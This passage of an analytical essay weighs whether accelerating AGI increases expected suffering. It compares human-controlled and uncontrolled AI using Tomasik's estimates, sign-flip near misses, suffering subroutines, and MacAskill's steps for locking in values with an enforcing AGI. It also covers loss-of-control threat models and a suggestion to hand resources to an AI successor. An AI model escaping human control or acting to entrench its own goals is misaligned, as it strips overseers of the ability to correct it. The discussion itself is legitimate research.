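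- **Safety policy must keep up.** Suppose governments improve safety by the calendar, so that the yearly risk is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and nobody survives.
- **The danger must come from being at a certain stage, and not from the act of moving through it.** A laboratory that runs risky experiments twice as fast may simply face the same risk in half the time.

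Trammell and Aschenbrenner think a sensible government would meet the condition on policy. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. If they expect rapid growth, they have more to look forward to, so they spend more on safety now. Acceleration would then tend to lower the cumulative risk or leave it unchanged, even under a planner who cares little about the distant future, though real governments may not behave like that planner.

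The last condition is the hardest for AI to meet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of a danger that comes from the transition itself is building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. If doubling the pace of development exactly doubles the yearly risk, the shorter exposure cancels the increase, so speed has no direct effect on total risk. If it more than doubles the yearly risk, because people have less chance to learn from one experiment before starting the next, faster development makes catastrophe more likely unless better policy compensates. The model therefore gives much stronger support for using AGI to shorten other dangers than for hurrying through the dangers of AGI.

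### Which catastrophes prevent expansion

Both studies treat all existential catastrophes as the same kind of loss. But an uncontrolled AI that killed everyone might still expand, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone before AGI existed would leave no AI to expand.

This changes what McAleese's figures imply for expansion. The one percentage point a year gained from safety research is mostly a shift from uncontrolled AI to human-controlled AI, and either might expand. The much smaller risks from pandemics and war affect whether any AI from Earth can expand at all. AGI would reduce many of these risks whether or not people controlled it, since machines aren't vulnerable to disease. An early AGI would therefore make expansion more likely by ending the period in which a disaster could prevent it.

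The table compares this effect with the effect of an earlier start. Its figures rest on three assumptions: AGI removes each danger completely, a one-year head start increases the suffering in an expanding future by one part in ten billion, and the risk from new technologies is the same every year.

| Danger that AGI would remove | Risk per year | Head start that would add as much expected suffering |
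|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 0.0001% | 10,000 years |
| All state risks, including nuclear war | 0.003% | 300,000 years |
| New technologies other than AI | 0.08% | 8 million years |

Even if natural disasters were the only danger, a year of exposure to them would matter 10,000 times as much as starting expansion a year earlier or later. These figures are guesses about rare events, but even if they were off by a factor of 100, the exposure would still matter more.

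Loss of control could matter more still if people and machines were not equally likely to expand. For each year of acceleration, the chance of expansion changes by roughly

r × q + a × (u − h)

Here r is the yearly risk that something else ends civilisation before AGI, q is the chance of expansion once AGI exists, and a is the increase in the chance that people lose control. The chances of expansion under uncontrolled and human-controlled AI are u and h. Suppose r is 0.08%, a is one percentage point and, for illustration, q is 80%. AGI arriving a year earlier then makes expansion 0.064 percentage points more likely by sparing civilisation a year of other dangers.

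If uncontrolled AI has a 90% chance of expanding and human-controlled AI has a 70% chance, acceleration adds another 0.2 percentage points to the chance of expansion. That is plausible if people sometimes choose restraint and uncontrolled AIs seldom do. If these chances are reversed, acceleration subtracts 0.2 points and makes expansion less likely overall. This could happen if many uncontrolled AIs had modest goals or stayed on Earth to reward themselves. The two effects cancel when human-controlled AI is about six percentage points more likely to expand. Nobody can estimate either chance that precisely, so McAleese's figures alone can't show whether acceleration makes expansion more likely.

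### Whether preventing extinction adds to suffering

If AGI prevents a disaster that would have killed everyone, the effect on suffering depends on what would have followed the disaster. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that most people who judge actions by their consequences should want humanity to survive. They concede that someone strongly focused on preventing suffering would regard space colonisation as bad if the universe were otherwise empty. But they offer such a person several reasons to reconsider, and a suffering-focused critic has responded to those reasons at length.

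#### Who would take humanity's place

Brauner and Grosse-Holz suspect that aliens, or a new technological species on Earth, would colonise space less humanely than human descendants, since people today probably share more values with their own descendants than with strangers. This argument should move pessimists more than optimists, because someone who expects human colonisation to go badly has reason to expect the alternative to be worse, while an optimist may think that the aliens would only do less good.

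The critic replied that even if a replacement for humans would be worse, extinction might not increase expected suffering, because there may be no replacement at all. Tomasik's calculations about aliens use the same reasoning. If humans were certain to expand and others had a 25% chance of replacing them, the others' expansion would have to be more than four times as bad for human extinction to increase expected suffering. Humans are also the only technological species anyone has observed. Their record includes both growing concern for strangers and the growth of factory farming, so it is hard to say whether they are better or worse than average.

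The critic added that latecomers would reach less of the universe. This matters little if the latecomers are a new species on Earth. If the reachable universe shrinks by one part in 10 billion a year, a delay of 300 million years would leave them only about 3% less than humans could have reached. The delay matters more for aliens who need billions of years to evolve, because much of the reachable universe would be out of reach by then. If intelligent life is as rare as the lack of alien visitors suggests, the chance that another species would replace humans may be small. The prospect of replacement would then be a much weaker reason for people who count only suffering to favor human survival.

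#### The option to stop

Survival also lets wiser descendants study the question and decide against expansion. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this option value, but they judge it to be small because only well-meaning and well-coordinated descendants would hold back, and they would probably have expanded fairly humanely anyway. In the worst futures, indifferent or malicious rulers would be in charge and would never use the option. In one model, where the value of the future probably lay between −0.9 and 0.9, the option was worth just 0.07.

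The critic agreed that the option is worth little and gave another reason. Cultures that discourage having children tend to die out, so the people who survive into the distant future will probably favour spreading life, whatever their other values. They may also discover their mistake only after the first probes have left. This is a fair worry. But selection works over generations, and AGI may make values permanent before selection has changed them much.

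#### Suffering that someone could relieve

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also count the chance of relieving suffering that already exists beyond Earth, though they think most of the hope lies in discoveries nobody can yet imagine. Their rough estimate assumed that future agents would put 40 times as much effort into aims we would endorse on reflection as into directly opposed ones. The critic accepted their other figures but thought 10 to 1 was the most anyone could justify, and at that ratio human survival would create more suffering than it relieves.

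No evidence supports either ratio, and a conclusion that changes between 10 and 40 is weak. Wild animals are a more concrete example. Humanity might one day help them, but even a one-in-a-million chance that survivors spread wildlife to a million planets like Earth, or simulate that much of it, would add as much expected suffering as all of Earth's wildlife now experiences. The prospect of helping animals on Earth could settle the matter only if the chance of spreading wildlife were much lower than that.

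#### Disasters that leave survivors

Most disasters that could kill everyone are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions and wreck society. The survivors might be poorer, more hostile and less humane, and they might build AGI in the middle of an arms race. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that the long-run benefit of preventing such catastrophes is about half that of preventing extinction. They expect even people with strongly suffering-focused views to welcome this benefit.

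The two sides come closest to agreeing here. The critic pointed out that a collapse might also reduce the chance of ever developing the technology for expansion, which would be a benefit if only suffering matters. But the critic still considered preventing the disasters most likely to destroy international cooperation promising. An AGI that prevented those disasters could therefore reduce suffering in the long run, as long as the race to build it did not damage cooperation just as badly.

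#### Whether survival now makes expansion likely

All these arguments assume that getting through the next century makes a vast future fairly likely. If every later century were just as dangerous, surviving this one would usually only delay disaster, and preventing extinction now would do little to make expansion more likely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that this cancels the enormous stakes only if the probability of reaching a future falls in proportion to its size. Anyone who is not certain that it does should give some credence to vast, reachable futures, and even a little credence leaves the expected stakes very large.

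The reply was meant to defend work on survival, but it applies equally to suffering. It supports treating the expanding future as important but doesn't show whether that future is good or bad. It also depends on multiplying small probabilities by enormous amounts, so people who distrust that procedure will reject the reply in both cases.

#### Why this is not advice

A finding that human survival raises expected suffering would not show that anyone should want humanity to die out. The calculation leaves out everything good that would be lost, and it counts killing people as bad only because of the pain they feel. Under most moral views, including many suffering-focused ones, it is wrong to kill people to reduce total suffering.

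The critic also opposed any attempt to raise the risk of extinction, especially a violent attempt. It would discredit the effort to reduce suffering and betray people with other values, with whom suffering-reducers have strong reasons to cooperate. It would also be more likely to damage the world than to cause extinction, and the survivors might then do worse. The critic recommended improving the future people are likely to have, for example by preventing the worst outcomes, without trying to change the chance of survival. Uncertainty about what would replace humanity supports this advice, because acting on a guess could easily increase suffering.

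### The sign of each effect

The table shows the effect of a one-year acceleration, assuming that all futures with expansion from Earth contain the same amount of suffering. The percentages use McAleese's figures and the illustrative 80% chance of expansion after AGI.

| What changes | Assumption | Effect on expected suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion starts a year earlier | The end has a fixed date, and a year at full size contains more suffering than a year now | Rises by about a ten-billionth of the suffering in an expanding future, times the chance of expansion |
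| All later history happens a year earlier | The end moves forward too | Falls by one year of present suffering |
| People spend a year less exposed to other dangers | Nobody would replace humanity | Rises by up to about 0.06% of the suffering in an expanding future |
| People spend a year less exposed to other dangers | The expected suffering from whoever replaced humanity would be greater | Falls |
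| People are more likely to lose control of AI | Uncontrolled AI is likelier to expand | Rises |
| People are more likely to lose control of AI | Human-controlled AI is likelier to expand | Falls, by enough to outweigh the reduced exposure if the gap exceeds about six percentage points |

If nobody would replace humanity after it died out, and AI is equally likely to expand whether or not people control it, acceleration raises expected suffering, almost entirely by making expansion more likely rather than earlier. That result could change if people and uncontrolled AI would cause different amounts of suffering once they expanded. On McAleese's figures, accelerating AI by a year shifts about twelve times as much probability from human control to uncontrolled AI as it removes from extinction by pandemics and other new dangers.

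## AI under human control compared with AI beyond it

The usual case for delay rests on that shift from human control to uncontrolled AI: acceleration leaves less time for safety work, so people are more likely to lose control. But this raises expected suffering only if uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering than human-controlled AI. If acceleration raises the chance of losing control by a, expected suffering changes by

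a × (U − H)

where U is the average suffering in futures with uncontrolled AI and H is the average in futures with human-controlled AI.

People who argue about AI safety have said a great deal about a and very little about U and H. Tomasik notes that an AI that ended all life on Earth could then create a great deal of digital life, so U isn't necessarily small.

### Tomasik's estimates

Tomasik compared the two kinds of future item by item, using arbitrary units and numbers he calls made up. Negative numbers represent suffering caused, and positive numbers represent suffering prevented. He uses "human-inspired AI" to mean AI that serves human values, which roughly matches human-controlled AI. He did not add up the columns.

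| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of AI systems that can suffer, such as robot workers | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme behaviour that people would think crazy | −10 | |
| Wild nature preserved on Earth and elsewhere | | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature | | −3 |
| Simulations valued for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadism | | −15 |
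| Enlarging the physical universe | −100 | −70 |
| New ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Most of the differences arise because people have more empathy than a typical AI would and want more complicated things. Tomasik expects experiments run by people to cause less suffering because of this empathy. Scientists already try to reduce the pain of laboratory animals, and they might do the same for simulated ones.

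Complicated human wants, however, might make AI under human control produce more suffering. A paperclip needs no further attention once a machine has made it, but a pleasant simulated life takes computing power at every moment. An AI serving people might therefore need more programs that are intelligent enough to suffer. This is why Tomasik gives it the worse score for suffering parts, even though people might design those parts more humanely. He scores the simulations people would value for their own sake at −100 because there might be so many that even a small share containing horrors would add up, though he does not think most would be miserable.

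The other large entries are even more speculative. Enlarging the universe means finding a way to change physics so that the universe is bigger, lasts longer or supports more computing. People would probably want this too, though some might object to creating new regions where atrocities such as the Holocaust would recur. The +50 stands for discoveries that nobody can imagine yet and that only someone who cared about suffering would use. Tomasik put a question mark beside the −10 for extreme behaviour. He meant an AI that uses all its resources to search physics for a way to get astronomically more of what it wants, perhaps by running enormous numbers of painful simulations.

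Taken at face value, the totals mean that human-inspired AI causes about 9% more suffering. On McAleese's guess that each year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, speeding up AI by a year would then reduce expected suffering by 1% of 18.2, or about 0.18 units. It would also avoid a 0.08% risk that civilisation dies out from other new technologies before AGI arrives. If nobody would replace humanity, avoiding that risk increases expected suffering by 0.08% of roughly 220 units, which is also about 0.18. The two effects cancel almost exactly only by coincidence, since both rest on guesses, but the result shows that a difference of only 9% between U and H can be enough to determine whether faster AI development increases or decreases expected suffering.

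### Which changes reverse the order

The gap between the totals is smaller than most of the larger entries, so changing one of those entries can reverse it.

| Single change | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI | Which causes more suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −210 | −228.2 | Human-inspired |
| Uncontrolled AI's parts suffer twice as much (−20 becomes −40) | −230 | −228.2 | Uncontrolled |
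| Uncontrolled AI's experiments are a quarter worse (−80 becomes −100) | −230 | −228.2 | Uncontrolled |
| Simulations that people value are a fifth less bad (−100 becomes −80) | −210 | −208.2 | Uncontrolled |
| People find better ways to reduce suffering (+50 becomes +70) | −210 | −208.2 | Uncontrolled |
| Sadists get no computing power (−15 becomes 0) | −210 | −213.2 | Human-inspired |
| Nobody can enlarge the universe (both entries become 0) | −110 | −158.2 | Human-inspired |
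| Uncontrolled AI wants to minimise something (−100 becomes +50) | −60 | −228.2 | Human-inspired |

Tomasik himself proposes the change in the last row. An AI with a goal such as eliminating cancer would do best in a smaller universe, since there would be fewer places for cancer to occur. Tomasik supposes that shrinking the universe is half as easy as enlarging it, so the entry changes from −100 to +50. This widens the gap, leaving human-inspired AI with nearly four times as much suffering. But it could undo one of the reversals above, because an uncontrolled AI with worse experiments would go from −230 to −80 if it were also a minimiser.

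Tomasik guesses that minimisers are less common than maximisers but doesn't know by how much. If one in ten uncontrolled AIs were a minimiser, the average for uncontrolled AI would be −195. He also thinks a sophisticated AI would probably have both kinds of goals, because a combination of pleasure and pain seems to work better than either alone.

Without the guesses about unknown physics and unimaginable discoveries, the totals are −110 for uncontrolled AI and −208.2 for human-inspired AI. Nearly half of the human-inspired total comes from simulations that people would run because they liked them. On this reading, the comparison depends largely on whether people would fill those simulations with characters who can suffer or with convincing imitations that can't.

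The totals establish little. If each entry is independently uncertain, with a standard deviation of half its size (a small error for a made-up number), the gap of 18.2 between the totals has a standard deviation of about 99, and the probability that human-inspired AI causes more suffering is about 57%. So the table is more useful as a list of things to find out than as a reason to prefer either kind of future.

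### Aims that are almost human

Tomasik's column for uncontrolled AI describes a machine whose goals have little to do with ours. But developers might also give an AI goals that are nearly right, and the small error might cause more suffering than a goal chosen at random. Tomasik calls this a near miss. (In ordinary accident reports the phrase means almost the opposite, an accident that nearly happened.)

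His essay on Reducing Suffering gives two examples. In the first, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy beings, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The brains it creates are a little abnormal and suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. In an earlier version of the example, the AI causes the damage by leaving out detail to save computing power. An AI built only to make paperclips would be very unlikely to make this mistake, because it would have no reason to fill the universe with people.

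The second example is a toy case that Tomasik hopes is unrealistic. An AI is instructed to maximise V, a perfect formula for everything humanity values. Then a cosmic ray hits a memory chip, or a programmer drops a minus sign, and the AI maximises −V instead. It works towards the worst possible future by human values, and the more precisely people have specified V, the worse the result.

Engineers could guard against this by using error-correcting memory or having separate teams write the formula. But people do make this type of mistake. In 2016, a Hillary Clinton campaign staffer told an aide that a suspicious email sent to the campaign's chairman, John Podesta, was "legitimate". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

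The second example implies that making an AI care about suffering could increase expected suffering. Suppose that an average future would contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposes suffering could remove at most that millionth, but if the sign of its goal were flipped, it would create nearly all the rest. The expected harm would then exceed the expected benefit if the chance of a flip were above about one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic. He suspects that concern for suffering is clearly good among people who can study such puzzles, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI.

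The same invented figure shows how much a rare error could matter for acceleration. If uncontrolled AI were normally twice as bad as human-controlled AI, shifting one percentage point of probability towards it would raise expected suffering by about 1%. Raising the chance of a flip by one in 100 million would have about the same effect.

Tomasik gives another example in which spreading good values might be harmful. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a computer might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Many people who care about animals value a cow more than 1/28 as much as a human. If they persuaded an AI to fill the universe with happy cows and it got the cows slightly wrong, the result would be worse by their own standards than if it had made the same mistake with humans.

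#### How safety research changes the risk

Tomasik argues that the risk of a near miss is greatest somewhere between doing no research on giving AI human values and doing that research perfectly. With no research, the AI's goals would be too far from ours for a near miss, and with perfect research they would match ours exactly. He compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue is zero at rates of both 0% and 100%.

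Acceleration probably means that developers will have done less of this research by the time AGI arrives. That makes near misses less likely if more research would still raise the risk of one, and more likely if the risk has already peaked. Nobody knows where the peak is. Human control also matters, because people who could still correct an AI would probably notice that the minds it was creating were suffering and fix the problem. The most dangerous combination is therefore an AI with nearly human goals that nobody can stop.

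Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall than other outcomes. An AI that had learned most human values would probably have learned that torture is terrible and would avoid creating tortured minds, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid torture simulations that produced useful data. An AI that misunderstood what a mind is might also create far fewer minds that can feel. But he thinks errors like the flipped sign could be so devastating that near misses might still be the greater danger.

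There is evidence that kindness can go wrong in this way. Some Buddhists free captive animals as an act of mercy, and hunters now trap birds so that people can pay to release them, then catch the same birds again. This trade exists only because people care about animals. But as Tomasik says, that concern presumably still prevents more suffering than it causes, so the example shows only that near misses happen. Near misses would decide the comparison only if an AI made the same kind of mistake on an enormous scale and nobody could correct it.

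### Superintelligence as cause and cure

Sotala and Gloor list near misses, which they call "flawed realisation" after Bostrom, among three ways a superintelligence could cause astronomical suffering. They give the example of Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought the improper dreams it might give women mattered more than the pain. An AI that learned its values from human history might give too much weight to such attitudes.

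The other two ways are suffering subroutines and "mind crime", Bostrom's term for mistreating conscious minds inside a simulation. Sotala and Gloor give a reason to fear that artificial workers would feel pain but no pleasure. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. A superintelligence that only wanted its workers to obey might have little use for positive emotions.

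Sotala and Gloor list several routes to these outcomes:

- **Indifference.** Developers fail to give the AI human values, and it creates suffering minds whenever they are useful.
- **Concern for humans only.** The AI cares about people, or about minds enough like theirs, and ignores the rest.
- **Impatience.** The AI wants as much happiness as possible and thinks every second of delay costs trillions of lives, so it builds robots that suffer because designing better ones would take longer.
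- **Freedom without rules.** The AI's creators have it give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy to use as they please, and some of the owners are cruel.
- **Extortion.** The AI creates suffering minds to put pressure on an opponent who cares about them.

Only the first route, indifference, requires developers to have failed to give the AI human values. An AI could follow the second, third or fourth route while doing exactly what its makers asked. So these three routes add to the suffering that occurs when AI is under human control, and better safety research would prevent them only if it also changed what people asked for.

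A superintelligence would need the same power to prevent suffering as to cause it. It might become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker with nobody above it, and could then prevent almost any outcome it disliked. Sotala and Gloor think other kinds of singleton, such as a world government, are unlikely to arrive soon. They see two ways ordinary technological progress could lead to disaster without a singleton.

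One danger is competition. Bostrom imagines an economy of digital workers copied from human brains and warns that the anxious ones might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor point out that this depends on happiness being profitable. The other danger is cruelty. Crowds once watched gladiators die. Many people still want criminals to suffer, and better technology could keep a prisoner alive and in pain indefinitely.

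Sotala and Gloor also report an argument for optimism from Ben West, who holds that people are "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people will give up factory farms when something cheaper comes along, just as machines reduced the demand for slaves. But West concedes that the cheapest way to make a convincing game character might be to make one that can feel.

Sotala and Gloor expect research that gives AI human values to reduce the risk of a future full of suffering, because few people want such a future. That would count against acceleration. But two of their own examples, factory farming and the slave trade, weaken the inference. Better ships made it possible to carry nearly 12 million Africans into slavery. In both cases, people seldom set out to cause suffering. They caused it because they wanted something else more than they wanted to avoid it, and an AI that served them faithfully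 would have helped them get it.

#### Making failure less harmful

Their case is stronger for measures to limit the damage if control fails. Preventing an AI from causing vast suffering should be much easier than teaching it everything people value. Developers might give it a simple, unambitious goal to fall back on if its main goal failed a safety test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, proposes never giving an AI a complete description of human values. If the AI's goal were then reversed, it would lack the information needed to create anything that people consider worse than death. Tomasik similarly says that, if control is going to fail, an AI that tries to minimise something would be far better than one that tries to maximise something.

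Measures like these reduce U without changing the chance of losing control, so acceleration might do most of its harm by leaving less time for them. Suppose people have a 50% chance of losing control, and uncontrolled AI would be 1% worse if it arrived a year earlier, because this work would be less advanced. On Tomasik's scale, the earlier arrival would add about one unit of expected suffering, nearly six times the 0.18 units that a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing control would save. This assumes that somebody would use the extra year for this work, and very few people do it.

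### Whether human control is safer

In 2024 Vinding wrote that it is unclear whether human control generally offers better prospects than loss of control where s-risks are concerned, and cited Tomasik's 52% probability that human control would mean less suffering. Campaigners for a pause usually treat human control as obviously better. Vinding is pessimistic about people because of their long record of moral failings, and because competitive pressures could shape human-controlled futures as much as any others. Vinding concludes that preventing horrific futures under human control is roughly as urgent as preventing them under AI control, and doubts that pushing for a pause is the best way to do either.

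One reader objected that Vinding never justifies this equality. A superintelligence would be far more powerful than humanity, so the suffering it caused would probably be on a much larger scale. That would be a strong reason to prevent superintelligence from being built.

The objection works if the alternative is humanity without superintelligence, but not as a comparison between U and H, because people who control a superintelligence have its power too. They could build as many computers as an uncontrolled AI could, and use them to run minds that are treated just as badly. So the difference in scale supports delay only if delay makes it more likely that nobody ever builds superintelligence, or that people choose to keep it small. If delay only moves the date, a powerful system arrives either way, and the amount of suffering depends on what that system does.

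*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) suggests that this two-way division is too simple. It separates human misuse of AI from uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and adds a third category, uncontrolled AI that has faithfully adopted flawed human values. Nobody could correct such an AI, and it might expand factory farming, spread wild animals to new places, or create more human lives like many of today's, including ones full of chronic pain.

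This third category matters for acceleration because it combines the disadvantages of controlled and uncontrolled AI. The AI would pursue the things that make Tomasik's human column long, but people could no longer change their minds and stop it. Technical safety research would not help much if it copied present values into AI but failed to keep the AI correctable. Leighton and Veldran therefore want developers to keep AI under responsible human control and make preventing suffering a priority in its design.

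### Whether human values are better

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) questions whether a future shaped by human values would be better than one shaped by AI, as most arguments for delaying AI assume. The post mainly addresses total utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. Barnett argues that for them, both research on giving AI human preferences and delaying AI to allow more of that research may be roughly neutral in value. In Barnett's view, delay is clearly good only for people who value the survival of the human species for its own sake.

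Barnett thinks the paperclip maximiser has misled people. Developers train AI largely on human writing, so even an AI whose preferences differ from ours will probably have absorbed many human ideas about what is good. Such an AI would probably be conscious too. Humans and octopuses both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in two such different animals, it may arise in many kinds of complex mind.

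Human preferences are not very utilitarian. Apart from having children, people bring conscious beings into existence mostly to use them, as with farm animals. Most people also want to leave wild habitats as they are. If people controlled AI, Barnett expects they would use it mainly to make themselves and their families richer. The cheapest design would determine whether the machines doing the work were conscious. AIs running an economy for their own ends would face the same choice, so there is no obvious reason to expect more conscious workers in one economy than in the other.

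In a comment on Barnett's post, a critic who works on preventing AI takeover replied that by-products of the economy hardly matter, because someone who sets out to create good lives can get vastly more value from a computer than would arise by accident in a factory. So the important question is who would do this on purpose. In the critic's view, people will probably become wiser over time, or at least get advice from wiser machines, and some will want to use their wealth for the general good. If only 10% of resources belong to such people and everyone else competes for status, the status-seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or on the prettiest stars, and the altruists could buy most of the computing power cheaply.

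Other critics added that some people hold utilitarian values, while nobody knows what an uncontrolled AI would value, so it would be strange to expect the AI to serve utilitarian values better. Barnett answered that AI might be more utilitarian than people, because people are not very utilitarian.

The critic's main point is a good one about happiness, which many people would create deliberately, but it applies poorly to suffering, because hardly anyone would deliberately create miserable lives. Apart from sadism, threats and errors such as a flipped sign, most future suffering would be a by-product, and Barnett's argument for rough equality is strongest for suffering of that kind. In Tomasik's table, for example, the entries for suffering parts of AI systems are −20 and −30, which are close enough to equal given how he arrived at them.

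The altruists could still reduce suffering by spending their share on preventing it, for example by paying other people to use humane designs or buying up computing power that would otherwise have run cruel simulations. An uncontrolled AI would contain no such minority unless somebody had put one there. This is the best reason in the exchange to think that H is smaller than U. It depends on the altruists caring about suffering in particular, since a minority that used cheap computing power to create as many happy lives as possible might produce much suffering by mistake.

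Barnett's point about training data also affects the risk of near misses. If an AI picks up nearly human values by learning from human text, its goals may be close to ours even without safety research. Tomasik's curve would then not start near zero, and faster development would be less likely to avoid near misses by leaving AI with alien goals. More safety research would be more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it.

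The same critic also concluded that if people and uncontrolled AIs would both waste most of the universe's potential, as Barnett's view implies, humanity should consider handing most of its resources to an AI successor with values that nearly everyone could accept as reasonable and good. A successor designed above all to avoid causing suffering might do better than either average. Designing one and persuading people to hand over power to it would take time, so someone who expects U and H to be equal could still have a reason to prefer a later AGI.

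## Time to prepare, and whose values last

Designing a careful successor and persuading people to treat digital minds well both take time, and earlier AGI leaves less of it. Usually this would matter only for a while, because later generations could correct earlier mistakes. But if AGI makes values permanent, when it arrives determines whose attitudes to animals, which institutions and how much knowledge about sentience will shape the rest of history.

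Let L be the probability that civilisation expands under values locked in soon after AGI arrives. Let S be the suffering in that future, and r the share of S that one more year of moral and scientific progress beforehand would remove. Accelerating AGI by a year then raises expected suffering by about

L × r × S

With invented figures of 20% for L and 0.1% for r, the increase is 0.02% of S, about two million times the effect of just starting expansion a year earlier. If values are getting worse, r is negative and acceleration reduces expected suffering.

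### How values could become permanent

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues that people who care about the long run should try to improve the future as well as make sure that humanity survives to see it. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but the future it would get is only a tenth as good as it could be. Making survival certain would add 2% of the best feasible future's value in expectation, while making the future as good as possible, with the same chance of survival, would add 72%. A common objection is that nobody can improve the distant future on purpose, because later events will cancel out the effects of what people do now.

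The fourth essay, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), answers that objection. It builds on *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Suppose one government or alliance dominates the world after AGI and wants its constitution to last. MacAskill describes how it could proceed:

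1. It gives an AGI the goal of enforcing the constitution.
2. It puts that AGI in charge of the country, or builds police and military machines that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their goals are still the same.

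MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Values could also last without a constitution of this kind. Rulers might stop ageing. People who can choose the preferences of their children and machines might pass on their own. A dictator could rule without secret police if every new citizen were designed to approve of the regime. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely.

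The point of no return might come before any of this technology exists. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure its power for the next twenty, and then the next forty, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* suggests another early deadline, when AIs take over the training of better AIs. Each generation of AIs would then shape the character of the next, with no people involved.

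Past attempts to fix values permanently have mostly failed. MacAskill attributes this to rulers dying, successors disagreeing with them and new inventions upsetting their plans, and argues that advanced technology could remove all of these causes. Lock-in would then be possible, but someone would still have to want it and succeed. A dictator might hand over power, and the plan above works only if people can give an AI a goal that stays fixed.

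MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. For example, there could be a one-in-three chance that everything is settled by 2100 and a two-in-three chance that nothing is. His estimate is about value rather than suffering, but it suggests that 20% is not an absurd guess for L.

L also depends on how long people wait between building AGI and making permanent decisions. If they waited decades, they could do much of their thinking with AI's help, and they would lose little from AGI arriving early. *Better Futures* lists ways to keep options open, including slowing the intelligence explosion and making commitments explicitly temporary.

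### Whether earlier AGI is worse for animals

The EA Forum held its *AGI & Animals Debate Week* in March 2026 on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist who works on strategy at Wild Animal Initiative, gave the statement about a 30% chance of being true and guessed that animals would do worse the sooner AGI arrived. If AGI arrives within about five years and goes well for people, Eckerström Liedholm expects it to go well only narrowly. There would have been little time to work out how to make it go well for animals too, or for attitudes to change.

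The argument assumes that successful alignment would give AGI roughly the values of an average person today, who tolerates factory farms and mostly ignores suffering in the wild. If those values were locked in, concern for animals would stop spreading. Eckerström Liedholm sees two ways for animals to do well. Values might stay open to change, or animals might benefit by accident, for instance if cultivated meat were cheaper.

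The 30% figure depends heavily on the definitions. AGI counts as going well for humans if they end up at least as well off as they are now, so a mediocre future can qualify. It counts as going well for animals if the ratio of their good experiences to their bad ones is above 1 and meaningfully higher than today. Simulated animals are included if they are sentient.

That second standard depends on the ratio of happiness to suffering, so the 30% is not the probability that animal suffering falls. Suppose animals now experience 8 units of happiness and 10 of suffering a year, and in some future they experience 200 and 100. That future meets the standard, although it contains ten times as much suffering. A future without animals contains no animal suffering, but it has no ratio to measure.

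The probability also depends on what counts as AGI going well for humans. In the *AGI & Animals Symposium*, a live discussion held the same week, Lee Wall said that AGI would not have gone well for humans if present values were locked in or power became concentrated. This definition excludes many of the futures in which people prosper and animals suffer, so someone who used it could share all of Eckerström Liedholm's expectations about the future and still give a much higher probability.

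Wall also thought it more than 85% likely that factory farming would be gone a century after AGI, because the best way to make meat probably doesn't involve an animal that can feel. Wall worried more about wild animals, because the belief that nature is best left alone might become permanent. *Animals will be ok if humans are ok* is more optimistic, arguing that people already care about animals and that even 1% of extreme abundance would be a great deal to share with them. But people who spent that 1% on new wilderness could easily add more suffering than they relieved.

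Another symposium participant thought a human-friendly AGI might be worse for animals than an uncontrolled one. The participant put the chance that an uncontrolled AGI would fill other planets with wildlife at 0.1% or less, and thought a human-friendly AGI was at least ten times as likely to do so. Because other planets could hold so many animals, the participant thought this small chance outweighed the likely end of factory farming. The participant held this view tentatively and expected digital minds to matter more.

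Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, estimated a 70% chance that aligned superintelligence would be good for animals. The sum behind it shows what extra time might be worth. Dickens gives a 15% chance that something like today's alignment techniques will work, a 15% chance that superintelligence is a long way off, and a 15% chance that humanity decides not to build it for now. In the last two cases, which together make 30%, researchers have time for a deeper solution, such as an AI that acts on what people would want after careful reflection. Dickens thinks such a solution would have an 80% chance of being good for animals, compared with 50% for today's techniques:

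(0.30 × 80% + 0.15 × 50%) ÷ 0.45 = 70%

The sum leaves out a 40% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone and a 15% chance that this whole way of thinking is wrong.

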